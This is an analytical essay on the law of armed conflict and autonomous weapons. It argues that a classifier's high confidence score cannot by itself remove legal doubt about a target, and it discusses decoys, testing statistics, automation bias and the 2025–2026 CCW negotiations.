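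The gap between label and status is narrower for some weapons. Sari compares two types, each modelled on a real Israeli system. The Harpy circles over an area and dives onto radars whose signals match a stored library of air defence systems, and those signals are the feature that defines this category of target. The second type is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a camera. It recognises learned visual features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones, and Sari accepts that its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. The rig's folded mast is one such visual feature. The case against the confidence rule is therefore much stronger for the drone than for a Harpy, although an enemy can also transmit a false radar signal.

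### How much evidence lies behind the score

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe the legal scholar Adil Haque's proposal for two separate requirements. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. It must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming any belief rather than suspending judgement.

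A softmax score can reflect at most doubt about which label fits best, not doubt about whether any label fits. It depends only on the gaps between logits, so an image that fits every label badly can score as high as a clear picture of a launcher. A person who glimpses a shape in fog may think it looks more like a launcher than a bus and still decline to identify it, but softmax always turns that comparison into a score.

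Scores often fall when pictures get worse, as in the fog example, and a threshold then works. But accuracy usually falls further than the scores do, and in the Air Force missile test the program kept giving high scores while most of its labels were wrong. A low score is therefore a good reason for doubt, but a program can give a high score even when it has almost no information about the object.

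Courts have looked for evidence of some substance. After the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether any credible intelligence supported treating it as a target. Sari notes that the judges found none, and that a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not a defence. Under the Pentagon's manual, likewise, being a man of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target. The resemblance between the rig's mast and launch tubes is the same kind of evidence, because it shows only that the rig fits a category.

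Schmitt and Thurnher propose a rule of thumb, which is to ask whether a reasonable human attacker with all the information available to the weapon would attack. A person looking at the drone's picture might recognise a drilling rig, or might see only an odd truck with a long frame on its back. Either way, a reasonable attacker with time to spare would look again, so the rule would forbid the attack that the drone, with its threshold of 0.95, would carry out.

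### An opponent who can raise the score

The Pentagon's manual, as Schmitt and Schauss quote it, recognises that soldiers have to make decisions "while enemy forces are seeking to deceive them". An opponent can raise a network's score with a plywood decoy of a launcher, so a high score does not show that doubt is absent.

People fall for decoys too, as both armies in Ukraine have found. If the law rejected every kind of evidence an enemy could fake, it would also reject photographs, radio intercepts and informants.

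After a first impression, an analyst can wonder why a launcher is standing in the open beside a road, and can call for another source. The network computes its score from the pixels, with no allowance for the chance that somebody arranged the scene. Under the confidence rule, the analyst then takes a high score to mean that no doubt remains to pursue. The network's errors are also more likely to repeat. Ten analysts might disagree about a dummy, but every drone with the same software will give the same image the same score, and an opponent who has captured one drone can try out dummies on it before deploying them.

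### Raising the threshold

If a score threshold of 0.95 is too low, an army could raise it to 0.99 or 0.999. This helps only if the higher threshold rejects a larger share of civilian objects and decoys than of real launchers, and it may not do so for good decoys.

Testing can show whether a particular threshold is strict enough, which is one of the rule's real advantages. The amount of testing is the difficulty. Suppose a district contains 10 launchers and 1,000 other objects, 9 of the launchers pass the threshold, and the army wants 95% of its alerts to be right. On average, fewer than half of one object among the other thousand may pass, because

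9 / (9 + 0.47) = 0.95

The rate of false alerts must therefore stay below about 0.047%. If testers show the software n independent civilian objects and none of them passes, the highest rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Setting p at 0.047% gives an n of about 6,300, so the testers would need that many civilian objects, representative of the district, with none scoring above the threshold. If the district had one launcher instead of ten, they would need about 63,000.

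A rich army could run this test in a place it could photograph freely. It would then know the error rate for the civilian objects present at the time, as seen by that sensor from those angles. It would know nothing about dummies the enemy built after the test, and it would have to start again if it moved to another district. Raising the threshold without such a test would reduce the number of alerts, but nobody could say how many of the remaining ones were right.

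### Where each rule begins

Under the presumption of civilian status, a person counts as a civilian until information shows otherwise. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, advises attackers to consider people of doubtful status to be civilians "until further information is available". The Pentagon's manual has also included this presumption since its 2023 revision.

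A classifier with a closed list of labels gives every input the label that fits best, even if none fits well, so it does not start from the civilian default. Sari argues that the threshold restores this default because the weapon holds fire when the score is below it. This is correct for every input that gets a low score. The table shows where the threshold rule and the civilian default differ, using a threshold of 0.95 and invented scores in the first and last rows.

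| What the sensor sees | Score for "rocket launcher" | Presumption and duty of verification | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher that people have watched firing | 0.99 | Attack permitted | Attack permitted |
| Lorry in thick fog | Below 0.38 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Drilling rig that nobody has identified | 0.98 | Hold fire and look again | Attack permitted |
| Static from a failing radio link | 0.96 | Hold fire and look again | Attack permitted |

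The rules give different results only when the attacker knows little but the score is still high, which is the case where a legal default is needed.

Article 52(3), read literally, does not cover doubt about what a machine is. But Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on objects outside the article's wording, and Schmitt and Thurnher hold that an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion about an object is unlawful anyway.

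A label can also lower the standard of proof that applies to it. Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, to borrow tiers of proof from American law on searches. Attacks on military personnel and equipment would require the least information, comparable to the "reasonable suspicion" that lets police stop someone. Attacks on objects that normally serve civilians would require more. This is sensible when the attacker knows which category an object belongs to. But if a classifier supplies the category, mislabeling the drilling rig as a "rocket launcher" puts it in the tier that requires the least information.

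### The four parts of verification

Sari divides target verification, which the treaty describes as a single act, into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal character, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was assessed.

| Part of verification | What it involves for the drilling rig | What the score contributes |
|---|---|---|
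| Gathering information | A second angle, a few minutes watching the crew, a map of local wells | A summary of one picture |
| Assessing reliability | Whether the software works on such machines, from this angle, against this enemy | Nothing |
| Legal character | Launchers are military by nature and drilling rigs usually are not | Nothing, because people decided this when they chose the target labels |
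| Confirming the individual target | Whether this machine is a launcher | Some evidence |

Sari would fill in the second row differently. In the article's account, a machine that matches sensor data to a stored profile at a prescribed level of confidence both gathers information and assesses its reliability. This seems wrong for a neural network's score, because the score comes from the same process whose reliability is in question. A witness who adds "and I am certain" has given no separate reason to believe the testimony. Similarly, a network that does badly on unfamiliar angles can produce bad scores as well as bad labels.

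Military practice, as Sari describes it, also separates identifying a target from checking the information behind the identification. In NATO's procedure, a step called quality control tests the intelligence behind a proposed target before anyone approves it. Sari calls this a second-order activity because it checks the results of identification without adding to them. The first precaution listed in the Pentagon's manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information used to judge that a target is military. A manual on air and missile warfare by a group of legal experts requires reliable, up-to-date sources and instructs attackers to take account of possible enemy disinformation. Denmark's manual states a preference for several independent types of information. A second network trained on the same photographs would hardly count as independent, since it may be wrong about the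 same objects.

An attacker could gain some grounds for trusting a high score by testing the classifier before the mission on local vehicles, civilian machines that resemble weapons, and known decoys. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could add to that assurance, but it accepts close lookalikes too often to remove the doubt. The assurance comes from the tests or the detector rather than from the score itself, and it extends only to the kinds of input they cover.

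The duty to verify targets also continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, an approved target list does not complete the verification of the people and objects on it, because the attacker must keep the information current. A score that a drone computed an hour ago, before the crew raised the mast, does not complete it either. Sari rejects a general requirement of human control but accepts that, other things being equal, the duty requires people to verify a target when they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. A parked rig that threatens nobody is a clear example of such a target.

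### Lenient standards of doubt

States disagree widely about how much doubt should stop an attack. The Red Cross commentary takes a strict view, requiring an attacker to seek more information even when doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic. According to Sari's summary, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Norway asks that an object be more likely than not a lawful target. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Expert manuals give no figure, and their test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, in Articles of War, conclude that little is settled except that the rule exists and does not demand absolute certainty.

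The objections to the confidence rule matter even to states with lenient standards. A lenient standard lowers the probability required for an attack, but the score is still not the probability that the target is a launcher. Norway's standard is the easiest to express as a number, since it requires a probability above one half. The rig's score of 0.98 is far above that. But the analyst who saw an even chance that the machine was not on the list put the probability of a launcher at 0.49, and on that figure the attack fails even Norway's test.

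The British and American standards refer to the commander's information rather than a score. A British commander decides whether doubt is substantial after assessing the information reasonably available from all sources, and the score is one of those sources. Schmitt explains in Articles of War that the American manual lets commanders attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions to verify the target. If a commander knows that nobody has tested the software on civilian machines, that is also information, and the commander can hardly ignore it in good faith. A commander who does not know this may have acted honestly, and the fault then probably lies with those who supplied the threshold without stating its limits.

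Schmitt and Schauss go furthest in making the standard flexible. They reject any fixed threshold and weigh what an attack would achieve against the harm it would do if the attacker were mistaken about the target. In their notation, an attack is justified when

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the desired effect and P_DE the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight given to unintended harm to civilians or their property, and P_UH is its probability. Each probability depends on p, the chance that the target is what the attacker thinks it is. If the weapon would destroy a launcher and a drilling rig equally easily, and destroying a launcher would certainly have the desired effect, the condition reduces to

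V_UH / V_DE < p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the greatest harm that the attacker may risk, as a multiple of the value of the target.

| p | Harm that the attacker may risk, as a multiple of the target's value |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

An attacker who uses the rig's score as p is allowed to risk harm worth 49 launchers. With the analyst's 0.49, the limit is slightly less than one launcher. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, since nobody can measure these values precisely. The table is only an illustration, but it shows that a flexible standard depends more on a sound estimate of p than a fixed one does, particularly near 1, where small differences in an overconfident network's score lead to large differences in the harm allowed.

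### Ruses, perfidy and Article 51(8)

Since the enemy can cause a misleading score, an attacker might try to shift the blame. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, including camouflage, mock operations, misinformation and decoys such as a plywood launcher. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by inviting trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying it. The treaty's examples include pretending to be a civilian. An armed crew that disguises its boat as a fishing vessel to get close and kill commits perfidy.

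An attacker must still take precautions when the enemy uses a ruse. But under the confidence rule, a high score would count as an absence of doubt, so the people who built a convincing enough dummy would in effect decide whether the attacker still had to verify the target.

Under Article 51(8), when one side violates the prohibitions in Article 51, the other side keeps its legal obligations to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. The prohibitions include using the presence or movements of civilians to shield military objectives, or to favour or impede military operations. An army would arguably break that rule if it put a pattern on ordinary buses so that enemy drones would label them armoured personnel carriers and waste munitions on them. This would also be hard to reconcile with Article 58, which requires each side to protect the civilians under its control as far as feasible.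 The army that struck a bus would still have had to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Read literally, Article 51(8) covers violations of Article 51 and not perfidy under Article 37 or lawful ruses, but in practice the attacker's duties are much the same. Neither the presumption of civilian status nor the duty of verification contains an exception for an enemy who cheats. It would also be odd if a lawful decoy released an attacker from duties that still apply when the enemy unlawfully uses human shields. After an attack by a boat disguised as a fishing vessel, a navy may reasonably keep its distance from fishing vessels, warn them off and look harder at the next one, but it may not lower the threshold for attack and treat them all as hostile.

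Radončić and Stanley-Ryan argue in Articles of War that defenders who exploit the presumption cannot expect attackers to stop protecting their own troops. They also argue that an attacker who disregards the presumption cannot meaningfully comply with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. An attacker who treats any score above a threshold as the absence of doubt disregards the presumption for every object that scores above it.

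### Scores as evidence, and honest mistakes

A score can still be good evidence. In the earlier example of a district with 100 launchers, 1,000 other objects and 100 decoys, an object picked at random has an 8% chance of being a launcher. After the software issues an alert for it, the chance is 49%. That is a large gain from one picture and worth using, but the object is still slightly more likely to be something other than a launcher.

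*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle when they call autonomous weapons unlawful because the weapons cannot reliably tell targets from civilians. The principle forbids making civilians the object of attack and forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a single mistaken strike does not automatically violate it. Trumbull, in Articles of War, adds that the law does not impose strict liability for harm to civilians. It requires attackers to make reasonable assessments in good faith, based on information they have or reasonably should have. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test, asking what the attacker could reasonably have believed in the circumstances.

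These points defend some attackers but not the confidence rule. A crew under rocket fire may reasonably attack a truck with long tubes on its bed if it has only seconds to respond and gets a score of 0.98, even if the truck turns out to be carrying pipes. The mistake is excusable mainly because of the rocket fire and the lack of time. On a quiet road, the same crew with the same score could have looked again.

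What an attacker reasonably should have known also changes during a war. Schmitt and Thurnher judge a commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon partly by how accurately the weapon can evaluate its surroundings and whether its settings suit them, and they warn that settings become less reliable the longer they stay unchanged. Reports of false detections also add to what a commander should know. A commander who trusts the classifier on the first day might plausibly plead ignorance of how it labels drilling rigs. Once the army has struck a rig, the next commander can plead ignorance only if nobody passed on the report.

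## What a high score can still contribute to a targeting decision

An army that rejects the confidence rule can still treat a low classifier score, or a warning from a detector of unfamiliar inputs, as enough to put a target in doubt. A high score cannot remove that doubt, so the information that justifies an attack has to come from another source.

The drilling rig would still appear on the analyst's screen as "rocket launcher 0.98". The label would be a reason to examine the rig before the hundred other vehicles in the area, and a second pass from another angle would probably show what it was. The rule favors doubt because acting on a wrong label could kill the drillers, which is much worse than an unnecessary second look or a missed launcher.

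### What a second look catches

In the earlier district example, 90 launchers, 10 ordinary objects and 85 of the enemy's 100 decoys triggered alerts. Suppose analysts now examine every alert and confirm 95% of the launchers, 10% of the ordinary objects and 60% of the decoys. These rates are invented.

| Situation | Share of alerts that are right | Share of confirmed targets that are right |
|---|---|---|
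| No decoys | 90% | 99% |
| 100 decoys | 49% | 62% |

The second look rules out nearly all the lorries and rigs, which resemble launchers by accident. It rules out far fewer decoys, because they are built to survive inspection. Under the one-way rule, the attacker goes back to verification, which a good decoy can also pass.

Human review protects against some manipulated inputs better than others. If an opponent prints a pattern that raises a bus's score from 0.60 to 0.99, the score puts the bus on the analyst's list but does not trigger a strike, and a person who looks at the picture will see a bus. If the opponent has tampered with the video link, though, the analyst sees the same false picture that the network scored.

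The one-way rule gives the enemy more reason to lower a score. A launcher painted so that it scores 0.50 now counts as doubtful. This need not matter much when an analyst is in charge, since other evidence can settle the doubt, and a crew that has watched the launcher fire can ignore its score. But an autonomous weapon has to hold fire, so the paint protects the launcher. That is a real military disadvantage, and commanders who keep missing launchers will be tempted to relax the rule.

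### Evidence that fails for different reasons

If a high score needs support, an army has to decide what counts as support. The value of a second source can be calculated by working with odds, the number of launchers for every object that is not one:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂

Each L is the rate at which a source accepts launchers divided by the rate at which it accepts other things. The formula is valid only if L₂ is measured on the objects the first source has already accepted. Without decoys, the district has 100 launchers and 1,000 other objects, so the odds that an object is a launcher start at 0.1. The classifier accepts 90% of launchers and 1% of other objects, so L₁ is 90 and the odds for an accepted object rise to 9, a probability of 90%.

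| Second source | Launchers both accept | Other objects both accept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Second network trained on the same photographs | 88 | 8 | 92% |
| Equally good source with unrelated errors | 81 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The second network looks as accurate as the first in testing, but it accepts most of the same rigs. Its L₂ is therefore only 1.2 among objects the first network has already accepted. The 88 and the 8 are invented. The third row needs a source whose errors have different causes.

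The tests on oddly posed vehicles showed that disagreement between similar networks is more informative than agreement. Under the one-way rule, a second network can therefore still raise doubt with little extra effort.

What the enemy would have to fake is a better test of whether pieces of evidence are independent than the number of sensors, since some dummies give off heat as well as looking right. A painted plywood launcher can pass for a real one in a photograph. To produce a matching radio intercept, the enemy must also transmit a false message, and to keep up the deception through an hour of watching, it needs a crew that behaves like a launcher's crew. Faking a rocket launch would be expensive.

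An autonomous weapon can do little of this checking itself. Sari points out that its sensors and computers are far more limited than the resources of a headquarters, and expects such weapons to do only the last part of target selection, such as matching an object to a stored profile. Before launch, people can supply other evidence about the area, for example that no civilian machines work there, but not about a particular object that the weapon has not yet found.

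Lawyers disagree about when the duty of verification must be completed. By Sari's account, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete it before launching the weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible because the operator does not yet know which object the weapon will strike. The assessment of whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on verification, so it would also be unfinished at launch. Sari therefore thinks some of the checking must happen in flight. If the only in-flight check is a comparison of softmax scores, the army is relying on evidence poorly suited to that part of the duty.

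### Analysts who defer to the machine

The second source armies usually have in mind is a person looking at the picture. An analyst's mistakes have different causes from a network's, as long as the analyst judges the picture independently.

In a 2024 experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of targets marked as enemy or civilian, then classified one of them from memory. An AI adviser then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed themselves 58% of the time in one version of the experiment and 67% in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

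The volunteers were not trained analysts, and their memories of the images were unreliable. Specialists who can see the image as they judge it do better, but still not well. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

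Neither experiment used military imagery or varied the displayed confidence score, so they do not show how analysts would treat a label marked 0.98. But their results make it unsafe to count an analyst's approval as independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst would reject 9 of the 10 false alerts in the district when working alone, but defers to the machine 58% of the time. With the machine's labels, the analyst would reject about four.

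Holbrook's volunteers committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, as analysts are usually advised to do, and still switched more than half the time. It would be safer to apply the one-way rule to people too, by recording the analyst's first answer and treating any disagreement with the machine as doubt, whatever the analyst says afterwards.

In its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a group of government experts discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but does not suggest how. At the group's September 2026 session, Singapore objected that a person cannot meaningfully intervene in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, an automatic transcript). The objection is fair for incoming missiles but does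 not apply to a parked truck.

### Three thousand trials without an error

Testing can show that a high score deserves some weight on its own. If a classifier is tested on 3,000 civilian objects and labels none of them a launcher above the threshold, the 3/n formula puts its false-alert rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That is a strong result, but it holds only if the trials are independent and run under the conditions the army will meet.

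| What the testers did | False alerts | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Showed 3,000 different objects | 0 | 0.10% |
| Showed 3,000 different objects | 1 | 0.16% |
| Showed 3,000 different objects | 3 | 0.26% |
| Looked only at the 100 objects filmed in snow | 0 | 3.0% |
| Showed 100 pictures of each of 30 objects | 0 | 9.5% |

The last row assumes that all pictures of one object give the same result, so the testers effectively ran 30 trials. Drone video makes it easy to mistake pictures for separate trials, because a few minutes of film contain thousands of frames of the same few lorries. The row for snow matters to an army that tests mostly in summer, because its overall figure looks excellent but the snow figure it needs in January is thirty times worse.

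Even if the network's actual false-alarm rate were 0.1%, it would raise about 20 false alerts over a town with 20,000 civilian vehicles, possibly more than the number of launchers there.

An opponent can also turn the arithmetic round. Suppose someone captures a drone and tries out different designs for a dummy or a painted pattern, and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the threshold. After 3,000 attempts, the chance that at least one design has passed is

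1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An opponent who runs as many trials as it took to reassure the testers has a 95% chance of finding an input that fools the network, and needs to find only one before copying the design. Random testing measures how often errors happen by accident. To learn about errors an opponent causes deliberately, an army has to pay people to search for them, and the useful result is how long the search takes.

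The count of test trials has to start again with each new version of the software. Under the December draft, states would review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and these ought to include retraining its classifier. The draft also calls for testing with realistic simulations, but it does not specify a number of trials or an acceptable error rate.

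### Radar signals and learned features

A match deserves more weight when the feature it relies on is closely tied to the fact that makes the target lawful. The table shows how much Sari's two types of weapon, modelled on the Harpy and the SPICE-250, differ in this respect.

| | Harpy type | SPICE-250 type |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon matches | Radar emissions | Appearance |
| Why a real target has the feature | An air defence radar has to transmit to do its job | Launchers tend to look alike |
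| Civilian objects with the feature | Few, if the library is specific | Pipe trucks, cranes, drilling rigs |
| What an enemy needs to fake it | A transmitter that copies the signal | Plywood and paint |
| How an enemy can hide | Switch the radar off | Nets, paint, a barn |

The Harpy also does not attack when a signal matches no entry in its library, whereas a softmax classifier picks a label even for an object unlike any it was trained on. Testers may be able to collect the signals of nearly every radar that operates in a region, but they cannot photograph every machine that might be parked there.

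For a Harpy-type weapon, a match can remove most of the doubt about what the object is, but it cannot rule out a false transmitter or show who lives next to the radar. Classifiers that combine sensors, such as a camera that confirms the shape of a vehicle already detected by its emissions, fall between emission matching and image-only classification. The case for relaxing the one-way rule gets stronger as the match depends more on things only a working weapon does.

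### Kabul and the comparison with people

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drone operators followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, believing that its driver worked for Islamic State and was loading explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers he was loading held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called it righteous, but the Pentagon acknowledged the mistake less than three weeks later. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war.

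The operators had time, several sources and a good view, and they were confident and wrong. Anyone who would forbid an army to rely on a score of 0.98 has to explain why it may rely on operators like these. On this argument, the fair test is whether a system using scores kills fewer civilians than analysts do. If it does, insisting that a score can never settle a targeting decision leads to more civilian deaths. Russia made a related claim to other states in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the humanitarian harm done in war.

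Comparing error rates is the right way to decide whether to buy a tool, and an army that has never measured its analysts' errors has no basis for dismissing a machine's. The analysts and the tool must be tested on the same objects, including decoys and equipment absent from the training data. The total harm matters as well as the rate. If analysts strike 20 targets a week and get 10% wrong, they make two mistakes, while a system that gets only 5% wrong but allows 200 strikes a week makes ten.

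Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, not just to do better than the average analyst. If a person and a machine checking each other do better than either alone, and there is time for both, the attacker has to use both. Evidence that the machine outperforms the average analyst would therefore show that it is worth using, but not that an attacker can stop checking once it gives a high score.

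Kabul is also a weak example for the confidence rule, because a classifier would have correctly labelled the Corolla "car" with a high score. The operators were wrong about who was driving and what was in the containers. They fitted each new observation to what they already believed, so eight hours of watching added much less independent evidence than it seemed to. Software might still have helped by giving them a reason not to fire. The investigation found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Under the one-way rule, a program that flagged a possible child, at any score, would have given the crew a reason to stop.

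### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, so the ICRC holds that the commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. This includes allowing for foreseeable changes between launch and strike. The ICRC would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and any others whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would confine the rest to places without civilians or civilian objects, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and require people to supervise them and be able to intervene.

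Deception makes this demand much harder to meet. A military can expect a capable enemy to use decoys, but it can't foresee their particular designs, because the enemy may not have built them yet. Even if a classifier's error rate on the test range is known, its error rate in war depends partly on what the enemy does.

Read strictly, the prohibition might then cover almost any weapon that uses a neural network to recognise targets in contested territory, so its scope depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Soldiers' reactions to a new ruse are also unpredictable, as defenders of these weapons can point out, but a unit that finds a plywood decoy launcher can warn neighbouring units the same afternoon, while a drone already in the air keeps applying the threshold it was launched with.

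The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes a narrower proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. This deals well with targets whose status changes, such as a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It would not protect the drilling rig. Rocket launchers are military by nature, so a drone that labeled the rig a "rocket launcher" would comply with the restriction and still strike it. The ICRC's other limit, on using such weapons where civilians are present, would protect the drillers.

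### The 2026 text on autonomous weapons

States discuss these proposals as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group had three years, up to 2026, to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus. Its December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and repeats the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The draft does not contain the words "doubt", "confidence" or "verify".

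By July 2026 the draft had come somewhat closer to the subject, since it now required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep that passage. The draft also no longer restricted the weapons to military objects. In September the ICRC asked for a limit to military objectives by nature, arguing that the draft's measures of control were already general and prescribed no specific thresholds. The ICRC was referring to areas and durations, but the draft set no threshold for scores either.

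Much of the September session concerned the phrase "human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgement". Israel preferred the new order because the old one could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people may exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its operating limits and deciding to activate it. A confidence threshold chosen before launch could qualify as judgement under that view, so the confidence rule could return without anyone having to defend it.

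According to another United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that some of them did not consider certain terms in the paragraph on understanding and testing to be agreed legal terms. He kept the terms and added clarifications. He deleted a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability that remained.

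A third United Nations transcript records him as saying that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon that is given a category of target and itself chooses which objects in that category to engage. So a drone sent to find "rocket launchers" is covered, even if it usually waits for an operator. A tool that only recommends targets to an analyst is not covered, although the confidence rule can do as much damage there.

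The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements as a definition, the application of existing law, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention doubt about a target's status or the scores that weapons act on in that summary. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. It also said the text should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

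States then had to decide in November whether to turn the elements into law. Midway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a majority of the parties favoured binding rules. But the conference works by consensus, and on 20 November it did not agree to open negotiations on a new protocol. The ICRC (2026) said the same day that it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The experts will go on drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Any state that wants the text to deal with doubt, or with the thresholds at which a weapon may act, has about two years to persuade all the others.
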